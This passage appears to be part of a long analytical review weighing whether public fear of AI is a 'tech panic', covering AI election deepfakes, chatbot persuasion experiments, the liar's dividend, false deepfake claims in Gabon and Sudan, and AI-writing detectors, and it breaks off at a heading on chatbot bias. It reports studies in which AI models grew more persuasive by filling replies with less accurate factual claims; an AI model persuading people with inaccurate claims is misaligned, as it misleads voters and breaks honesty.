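*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), by Grady and Castro, describes a cycle in which fear of a technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. The paper places generative AI in the rising phase and advises policymakers to put off laws aimed at it until the panic has passed. It was published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation has received money from technology companies. The paper does show that some alarms about AI were false. For example, a campaign group claimed that Microsoft had trained a voice model by secretly listening to Teams users, when the company had used a public collection of recordings.

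The historical part of the argument is weaker. Its main examples are printed books, recorded sound and film, all of which we came to accept, but even these did harm that the account leaves out or plays down. The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* glorified the Ku Klux Klan and helped to revive it, and the economist Desmond Ang has found that lynchings and race riots rose in counties when the film arrived. Black Americans campaigned against the film from the start. Thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs when films gained sound.

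Fears also fade because people act on them. Grady and Castro mention that American musicians ended their 1942 strike against recording in return for royalties, so they had won a payment by the time the worry died down. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites portable cameras as an early case of a "privacy panic cycle" and suggests that some concerns about AI may fade in the same way. But alarm about snapshots and the popular press also led two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, to propose a legal right to privacy in 1890. People may have stopped worrying about cameras partly because the law had begun to protect their privacy.

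The cycle predicts that familiarity will reduce fear. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* gives some support to this, finding that people with personal experience of a new technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. So far the prediction has failed for AI. Far more Americans use it now than in 2021, and concern in Pew's surveys has grown over the same period. Concern may not have peaked yet, but the cycle has no timetable, so no amount of waiting could prove the prediction wrong.

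Another reply is that the people who build AI share the alarm, whereas comics publishers did not warn parents about comics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers later that year, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of those invited did not answer, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

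Wertham and Preston were experts too, but on children. They had no special knowledge of how comics or radio worked, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the methods behind today's AI. Their alarm is therefore better evidence than Wertham's, though not proof, because insiders also get things wrong. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree safety rules. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years because the work proved much safer than feared. But the chemists who warned in 1974 that spray-can gases could destroy the ozone layer were right, and Hansen and Tickner include that alarm among their 28 real risks.

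Experts don't agree about AI either. Those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were more hopeful than the public. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) suggested that Elon Musk's warnings might be self-promotion. It also said it was hard to imagine AI replacing programmers any time soon, and compared a chatbot's awareness with that of a phone's autocorrect. AI has since progressed faster than such comparisons suggested.

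Some writers call only part of the alarm a panic. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) accepts that bias, opaque decisions and weak oversight are real problems, but calls fears of human extinction "clearly exaggerated" without estimating the actual risk. It recommends focusing on harms that auditors can observe. That is reasonable advice for running an audit, but using it to judge which fears are true would rule out every danger that has not yet happened.

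The public reaction to AI seems to meet three of the five criteria. There is plenty of concern and a fairly broad consensus, and widespread distrust of AI companies' leaders suggests hostility. The reaction is not volatile, because concern has grown over five years and shows no sign of collapsing. Nobody can judge whether the gravest fears are disproportionate, since that requires the estimate of the true risk that Waddington asked for.

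Cohen would probably have hesitated to call worry about AI a moral panic. He did not count the scare over mad cow disease as one, because people mainly feared a technical danger and were not condemning anyone's morals. Much of the worry about AI is also fear of a technical danger. The label fits single episodes better, such as the headlines about Facebook's chatbots and their secret language, where reporters could have checked the facts within a day.

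## Does believing in AI interference weaken trust in democracy?

Unlike most fears about AI, fears about its use in elections could be checked on specific dates. In 2023 and 2024, nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in a national election, and many prominent people expected AI to do serious damage. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI fakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In a survey of eight countries, including Brazil, Japan and the United States, 84% of respondents were also concerned about people using AI to create fake content.

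Someone who believes that AI decided an election has little reason to accept the result, even if AI changed no votes at all.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, compared the forecasts with what investigators found afterwards and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on elections. Much of their evidence comes from counting deepfakes (recordings or images that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened) and other AI-made content.

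| What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1% |
| Items checked by professional fact-checkers in Bangladesh | 1.9% |
| Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project in the US | about 6% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections worldwide | under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |

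The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or AI-assisted disinformation during the UK's general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Most false content used older methods, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

Like the incident databases, these counts miss whatever nobody reported, and fact-checkers are least likely to catch the most convincing fakes. The counts also don't measure influence, since a single fake could matter more than a thousand others if it reached the right voters at the right time.

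Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as gaps between the polls and the results. The absence of such traces would rule out only a large effect. Final polls often miss by two or three points, so AI could have moved one voter in a hundred undetected. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence".

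They also doubted that AI could move many voters, because political persuasion rarely works. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with very little effect. In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of the argument, Simon and Altay add that voters' attention is limited and that people mostly look for misinformation that fits what they already think, so many new fakes would compete with the old ones for the same small audience.

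Motyl and Gurley, in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, cite a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw what they believed to be AI-generated election content. This is consistent with the counts, because much of the AI content in these elections was satire or open propaganda. One review of cases from around the world classified half of the uses as not deceptive. A voter could therefore see many AI images without seeing one that was meant to deceive.

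### The Slovak recording

The most famous alleged case of AI deciding an election came from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced it. Šimečka's party then won 18% of the vote and lost to the party of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia, which won 23%. Some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake.

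The deepfake was real interference, but its effect is disputed. To reverse a five-point gap, the clip would have had to move about one voter in forty from Šimečka's party directly to Fico's, or more if it only persuaded people not to vote. That isn't impossible, but nobody has shown that it happened. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whose 2024 study Simon and Altay quote, called the deepfake explanation "reductive". In their view, Slovaks already distrusted their institutions, and many were sympathetic to Russia. Those attitudes probably explain both why the clip spread and why Fico won.

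Without a survey of who heard the clip and believed it, we can't say how many votes it changed. The claim that it decided the election went well beyond the evidence, as would a claim that it had no effect.

### Since 2024

Campaigns used AI far more in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for adverts that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. It searched news reports and AI disclaimers, and its staff watched for artificial images in the adverts they were already tracking. In May, the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on such adverts at $19.7 million or more. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that by early September the count had risen from 33 adverts to 164, and spending on them was just under $80 million. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers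 Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 adverts by mid-October.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, put that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. About 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large partly because the implied 2024 total is only about $60,000, and few people may have been looking for AI adverts that year.

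Even so, these adverts were a small part of the campaign. Total spending on political adverts had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the AI adverts it had found by September accounted for less than 3% of spending. The project warns that it misses some AI adverts.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one count carried no disclosure, so many viewers may not have known that the videos were made with AI. The adverts also differed in what was false. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee published one in which an artificial James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, reads out posts from X. PolitiFact (2026) found that Talarico had written the posts but that the footage was fake,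 so the advert would be included in a count of deepfakes but not in a count of false quotations.

The 2026 figures show that campaigns no longer rarely use AI to persuade people, which removes one reason for calling the fears overblown. They don't show that it persuaded anyone. The $187 million was the cost of promoting the adverts, and it is as hard to change a viewer's mind with an AI advert on television as with any other.

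Experiments with chatbots are a bigger challenge to Simon and Altay's argument, because they measured persuasion directly. In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of video adverts in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points.

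In the same month, *Science* published three experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little, as Simon and Altay had predicted, partly on the basis of an earlier study by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts.

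The researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, and few Trump supporters would choose to spend several minutes with a Harris chatbot without pay. If one voter in fifty talked to a campaign's chatbot and 3% of those voters switched sides, the margin would move by 2 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.12 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That would decide only a very close race, and the other side could use a chatbot too. The effect could be much larger if an assistant that millions of people already use began to favour one candidate.

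Simon and Altay's conclusion about 2024 still looks right, because nothing published since shows that AI changed a national result that year. Their scepticism about claims that AI will upend future elections is weaker, because campaigns now use AI far more and it can persuade people when they engage with it. Linzer and Harper (2025) made a similar point in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warning that the success of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

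### Worrying about other voters

People can believe that fakes are deciding elections without having seen a convincing one, if they think other people fall for them. The *third-person effect* is the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself, which can't be true of everyone. The American sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983, and researchers have since found it for pornography, propaganda and negative political advertising.

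Altay and Acerbi (2023) investigated why people worry about misinformation, using four surveys of about 300 people each in Britain and the United States. The third-person effect was the best predictor of how dangerous someone thought misinformation was, particularly the belief that distant strangers, rather than friends and family, are easy to fool. People who worried more were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation, which would help the alarm spread.

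*Presumed influence* is how strongly a person believes that some content sways others, whether or not it does. It could damage trust in elections because people accept defeat more readily when they think the contest was fair. A voter who hears that deepfakes are everywhere might be confident she can spot them but assume millions of others can't. If her candidate loses, she may suspect that the winner's voters were tricked, even if neither she nor anybody she knows believed a fake.

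In *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others*, Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) looked for this pattern in the United States. They recruited 2,474 people from an opt-in panel in March 2020, during the Democratic primaries, and analysed the answers of 2,423. Each person rated how much misinformation influenced them and how much it influenced other voters. The researchers measured satisfaction with American electoral democracy by averaging answers to three questions.

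The more people thought misinformation influenced others, the less satisfied they were with democracy, after the researchers controlled for how much people thought it influenced them personally. The standardised coefficient was −0.22, so someone whose estimate of the influence on others was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five people in six, if the answers followed a bell curve) was on average 0.22 standard deviations less satisfied. These estimates accounted for 4.7% of the variation in satisfaction. The link was about equally strong among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

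People who followed political news closely were more satisfied with democracy overall. But among Democrats and independents, close followers also thought misinformation had more influence on others, a belief associated with lower satisfaction.

A survey taken once can't show whether the belief or the distrust came first. Someone who already thinks American democracy is failing may look for an explanation and settle on other people's gullibility. Nisbet and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about which causes the other.

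### Does telling people about misinformation lower their satisfaction?

In two studies published in 2026, Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and R. Kelly Garrett sought stronger evidence of cause and effect. Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* summarizes them. Like the 2021 survey, both studies concerned misinformation in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

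The first study surveyed the same Americans every three weeks from September 2020 to January 2021, before and after the presidential election. YouGov invited 1,780 members of its opt-in panel, and 1,400 answered the first questionnaire. The analysis covers the roughly 670 who answered all eight questionnaires. They rated how widespread misinformation had been in the election, how much it influenced them and others, and how satisfied they were with the way democracy was working.

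Mortenson and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which compares each person with that same person at other times. In simplified form, it is:

satisfactionᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁ × prevalenceᵢₜ + β₂ × persuasivenessᵢₜ + other factorsᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

*i* is the person and *t* is the round of questions. Prevalence is how common the person thinks misinformation is, and persuasiveness is how much they think it sways others. The term αᵢ captures everything about a person that stays the same, such as upbringing or a gloomy temperament, so those things can't produce a false link. The estimates were −0.10 for prevalence and −0.13 for persuasiveness. People's satisfaction tended to fall when they came to think misinformation was more common or more persuasive.

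The link with persuasiveness was strongest among liberals, at −0.25, weaker among moderates, and statistically undetectable among conservatives. The election could explain part of this, because people usually become more satisfied with democracy when their side wins. A liberal who feared in October that lies would re-elect Donald Trump might have felt better about both democracy and other voters once Joe Biden had won. The model can't remove the effect of an event that changes both answers at once. It can't rule out reverse causation either, as Mortenson and colleagues acknowledge.

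An experiment avoids both problems. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, Mortenson and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups. Four groups saw an infographic describing online election misinformation as common or rare, and as influential or not. The fifth went straight to the questions. The final sample was 2,177 people.

| What the infographic said about misinformation | Satisfaction compared with no infographic | p-value |
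|---|---|---|
| Common and influential | −0.26 | 0.032 |
| Common but not influential | −0.26 | 0.027 |
| Rare but influential | −0.15 | 0.226 |
| Rare and not influential | −0.38 | 0.003 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the message had no effect, and results below 0.05 are usually called significant. Mortenson and colleagues had expected the last message to reassure people, but satisfaction was lower in that group than in any other. They suggest three possible reasons. People who learn that misinformation isn't to blame may conclude that something deeper is wrong with the country. They may reject a message that contradicts years of news coverage, and this group did rate its infographic less credible than the other groups rated theirs. Or merely mentioning misinformation may worsen people's view of democracy, although this fits badly with an earlier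 experiment in which a measured news story did less harm than an alarming one.

The four drops in satisfaction were small, between about a twelfth and a fifth of the standard deviation, which was 1.8. The researchers measured them minutes after people saw the infographic and didn't ask again a week later, so the drops may have faded by the time anyone voted.

There is also reason to doubt that the messages caused the whole drop. The researchers made four comparisons but did not tighten the threshold for significance, because they had planned all four in advance. With the usual stricter threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 ÷ 4), only the message that misinformation was rare and not influential would have a significant effect, and that effect was the opposite of what they predicted.

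The other problem is that the groups may not be comparable, because only people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension test to remain in the analysis. About 650 people entered each group, and the published statistics imply that about 540 remained in the group that saw nothing but only about 410, on average, in each of the other four. If careful readers tend to be less satisfied with democracy, removing careless readers from only those four groups would lower their average satisfaction, whatever the infographics contained. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and race, but this may not fully correct the problem. A better comparison would have shown the group that saw nothing a neutral infographic with its own test.

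The experiment does show that messages can change what people believe about misinformation. In 2023 Altay and Acerbi wrote that it "remains to be proven" that alarmist accounts make people think misinformation is more common. In the experiment, people who read that it was common rated it as more common. One picture doesn't do much to change beliefs formed over years, though, and the infographics explained only 3.9% of the differences between people's ratings and 1.2% of the differences in how persuasive they thought misinformation was.

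An unrestricted gift from Meta helped fund Northwestern's part in the work, and Meta has an interest in a finding that fear of misinformation does more harm than misinformation itself. Mortenson and colleagues say their findings don't reduce the platforms' responsibility to moderate false content.

### AI, jobs and satisfaction with democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, studied beliefs about AI's effect on jobs, not elections. They first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for politics, background and attitudes to technology.

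The data are from 2021, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The figures match a Special Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey that *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* dates to April and May of that year. That was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most respondents had probably never knowingly used a chatbot. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly above the midpoint of 3, though ScienceBlog calls it "well above". Europeans were therefore closer to divided than to convinced that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

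As with misinformation, dissatisfaction with democracy may have come before the beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks the government serves the rich may expect it to let companies replace workers with machines.

To test for cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some people read that AI would replace human labour, and others that it would create new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result from a single American experiment with 400 people. The result appears reliable in that it has recurred each time.

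What it means depends on whether there was a neutral group. The paper's abstract and LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), an announcement from the Munich university where Granulo works, describe only two groups, and neither mentions a third that read nothing about jobs or something neutral. With two groups, the experiment measures only the gap between them:

trust(create) − trust(replace) = [trust(create) − trust(neutral)] + [trust(neutral) − trust(replace)]

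The first bracket is how much the hopeful message raised trust, and the second is how much the gloomy one lowered it. Either one could account for the whole total. If most people already expected AI to replace workers, the gloomy message contained nothing new to them, and much of the gap may have come from the hopeful one. Both messages may even have lowered trust by different amounts, as all four infographics seemed to do in the misinformation experiment. Comparing the two groups alone therefore supports the narrower claim that people's trust depends on which message they hear, but not the title's claim that seeing AI as a replacement for labour "reduces" democratic legitimacy.

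ScienceBlog describes the effect in the British experiment as "very large". That would be surprising for a short text about the future, when months of political advertising have little effect on voters. One possible explanation is that people who had just imagined a future without enough jobs reported how they would feel in that future, not how much they trust their government today. They may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. To find out whether the effect lasts, the researchers would have to ask again after a few weeks, without mentioning AI first.

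The finding about engagement matters more for AI policy, if it holds. People who fear for their jobs have the most reason to demand a say in how companies use AI, yet in these experiments the gloomy story made them less willing to take part. However, people who say they are less willing to get involved may still vote.

### What people did

Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about how people will behave when an election goes against them. The clearest modern case of a belief in interference damaging a democracy had little to do with AI. After the 2020 American election, Donald Trump and his allies claimed that fraud had cost him victory. Courts and election officials found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result, but on 6 January 2021 a crowd of people who believed them attacked the Capitol. Nobody could have predicted this from the drop in satisfaction of a fifth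 of a standard deviation in the misinformation experiments. In 2020, a leader people trusted told them repeatedly that they had been robbed.

Institutions can also act on a belief in interference before anyone has measured its effect. On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise leader. The court's reasons included the undisclosed use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. It did not estimate how many votes this had changed, though it may well have been right that the campaign broke electoral law. More than nine million people had to vote again.

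In Slovakia, Michal Šimečka accepted the result even though he had better grounds for complaint than Trump: someone really had faked his voice two days before the vote.

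## What happens when people take genuine recordings for AI fakes?

Michal Šimečka truthfully called the Slovak recording a fake. Other politicians have said the same about real recordings, and audiences sometimes decide on their own that a real recording is fake.

A *perceived deepfake* is a genuine recording that its audience takes for an AI fake. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by falsely claiming that real evidence against them is fake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend", reasoning that the more people know about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to deny a real recording. A perceived deepfake doesn't require anyone to lie, and a liar gains this advantage only if people believe the lie.

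### Gabon

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and stayed abroad for months. Africanews' *I am now fine, Ali Bongo tells Gabonese in New Year message* (2019) reports that in the next two months the public saw one photograph and two silent videos of him. Rumours spread that he was incapacitated or dead. On 31 December the government released a New Year's address he had recorded in Morocco.

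According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), viewers were suspicious because Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate, and his eyes seemed out of step with his jaw. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo for president, argued that the video was a deepfake. Before dawn on 7 January, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and called for an uprising, which failed within hours.

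Specialists consulted by Mother Jones were unsure whether the video of Bongo was a deepfake. Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, thought something looked wrong but would not give a verdict. Deeptrace Labs, a company that detects fake videos, did not believe it was a deepfake but could not be certain. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported that later forensic analysis had found no manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding how ill Bongo was, also thought the man in the video was Bongo and that his stroke explained why he looked different.

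Several accounts blame the suspicion for the coup attempt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno write in *The Liar’s Dividend* (2024) that the deepfake allegation "helped to spur" the attempt, and MIT Technology Review argued that the mere idea of deepfakes sped up the crisis. Neither offers evidence beyond the order of events and the soldiers’ mention of the video.

The soldiers' own words suggest a different reason. According to the German broadcaster DW, their leader said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties. *Gabon*, by Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that first drew attention to the deepfake theory, quotes their complaint that officials were putting a patient who had lost many of his faculties on display. The soldiers presumably thought the man in the video was real. They would have had the same stated reason to act if nobody in Gabon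 had heard of deepfakes. The deepfake theory may still have made the government look more deceitful, but nobody seems to have interviewed the plotters or surveyed the public to find out.

Viewers have made the same mistake elsewhere, often when a leader looked odd and there were already rumours about their health. The BBC's *False claims of 'deepfake' President Biden go viral* (2022) concerns a genuine video that the Democratic Party posted. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes a similar reaction to a video of Donald Trump. One specialist found no sign of AI in the video, and another researcher's tests were inconclusive.

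### Sudan

Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. AI fakes were still rare on Sudanese social media, but people often dismissed recordings as AI-generated.

In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted a recording in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found that AI had produced it. Mohamed sorted 106 of the most liked replies and found that 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Few of the sceptics seem to have detected the fake, because only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. The most common reason, at 37%, was distrust of Gould. Another 16% came from people who seemed to accept the recording but rejected Gould's account of it, for example arguing that the army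 was right to use the buildings. Mohamed counted these people as distrustful too.

The other case began in July 2023, when a recording leaked of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others discussing the 2018 revolution in embarrassing terms. Ardol said AI had made it, but investigators found that it was genuine. Of 105 replies to his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9%, or two people, believed him.

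Mohamed concludes that people judged recordings by their political loyalties more than by any skill at detecting AI. The replies to Gould fit this well, the replies to Ardol less so. The most common reason for rejecting Ardol's excuse, at 35.2%, was that AI could not have made such a recording. One commenter pointed out that two voices overlapped while a satnav talked in the background. That was a sensible technical argument in 2023, but it would be far weaker today because AI audio has improved so much.

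The figures come from replies to two posts on X, which Mohamed picked by number of likes and coded by hand. People who reply to political posts tend to care more about politics than those who just read them, so the percentages do not describe Sudanese opinion in general.

A rumour about the paramilitaries' leader, known as Hemedti, had more success than Ardol's excuse. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that any footage of him showed an AI fake, a twin or even a robot. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him after hearing it, 52.6% thought the video was real, and the rest rejected it or were unsure. Many Sudanese had reasons to want him dead, which may be why the rumour lasted. Ardol tried to use it too, saying in his statement that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's.

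### Does the excuse work?

In September 2025 a reporter asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had confirmed it was real, and added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

Schiff and colleagues tested this kind of excuse in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response, while others saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each excuse raised support for the politician compared with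 silence, in standard deviations.

| Excuse | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what's true" | +0.17 | No detectable effect in either test |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | None in February 2021; +0.14 in November 2022 |

For text, the effect was substantial. In the first experiment, 44% of readers who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw an excuse. Excuses reduced opposition even among people from the opposing party.

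The excuse that a recording was fake failed in three of four tests against video. It worked in the fourth, which took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. People had also become more familiar with deepfakes, and the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. If greater familiarity explains the result, the excuse probably works better now, but a single positive test may also be luck.

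Calling a story fake may not work much better than an ordinary denial. In a separate experiment, it raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology, but by only 0.06 compared with a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. The excuses did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, though at most a third of participants trusted the media in the first place. Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check could wipe out the liar's gains.

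A newer study is less reassuring about video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the average ratings were 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The difference is roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text.

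Part of that difference probably comes from the apology, since a politician who apologises confirms the accusation. No group saw the politician stay silent, so we don't know how large that part is. Disbelief in the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Viewers who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, but for one of the two politicians their average rating was 4.12, on a scale where 4 meant "undecided". The participants didn't know the politicians and had no journalist or eyewitness to contradict the lie.

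Other people can make the accusation too. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic political speech about the EU's climate plans, followed by a bogus fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted for the three days of the study, but neither changed people's views on the policy. People found the deepfake label less believable than the inaccuracy label, so a liar who only wants to spread doubt may do better to call a video inaccurate.

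### When warnings make people doubt real videos

News stories about deepfakes often urge voters to be suspicious of what they watch. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested that advice in two online experiments. People who were given information about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but they were more likely to believe that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones.

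Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and F the share of genuine items that the person wrongly calls fake. The ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose that before a warning someone calls 50% of fakes and 16% of genuine videos fake, and afterwards 69% and 31%. The person catches more fakes, but d′ is about 1 both times, so the only change is that they say "fake" more readily. If 10 of the next 1,000 videos they see are fakes, the warning helps them catch about two more and makes them reject about 150 more genuine ones.

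Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found broadly the same pattern with news headlines and images rather than videos. They randomly assigned some of 897 Canadian adults to watch short videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce disinformation or art. Watching them made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

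Both studies may overstate what happens outside a survey, because they asked people to judge whether each item was true. Tulin and colleagues cite research suggesting that in everyday life people do this unprompted less than 10% of the time. The studies may also understate it, because participants received one short message, while real audiences have heard warnings about AI for years.

### Genuine writing that looks like AI

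People also mistake human writing for AI output, and the person accused is often a student. Universities began using AI detectors in 2023, and the early ones were poor. In OpenAI's tests, its detector flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it that July.

Detectors made more errors with some writers than with others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test. On average the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI, but they were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Many detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary.

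Detectors have improved since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared four detectors and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI. The commercial detectors did much better than the free one, so a student's risk of a false accusation depends on which one the university uses.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, a company that checks essays for plagiarism. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt calculated that at this rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022.

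The chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 85 of them and 9 of the others, so about one accusation in ten is false. If AI wrote only 20, the detector flags 17 of them and about 10 of the others, so more than a third of the accusations are false.

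In October 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about nine in ten of them over AI. The university dismissed roughly a quarter of the cases after investigating. Staff had asked some students for handwritten notes and their internet search history to prove the work was their own. The university took about six months to clear one nursing student, and withheld her results while she was applying for graduate jobs. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

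## Is a chatbot biased if its users think so?

A student accused of using AI can produce notes and drafts, but a company accused of building a politically biased chatbot has no such simple evidence, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. *Perceived slant* is the political leaning that readers see in an AI system's answers, and researchers measure it by asking readers. Alternatively, they can give the system a political questionnaire and score its replies as they would a person's. Studies of both kinds have mostly found that chatbots lean left by American standards, though neither method quite measures the answers an ordinary user gets.

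### What readers see

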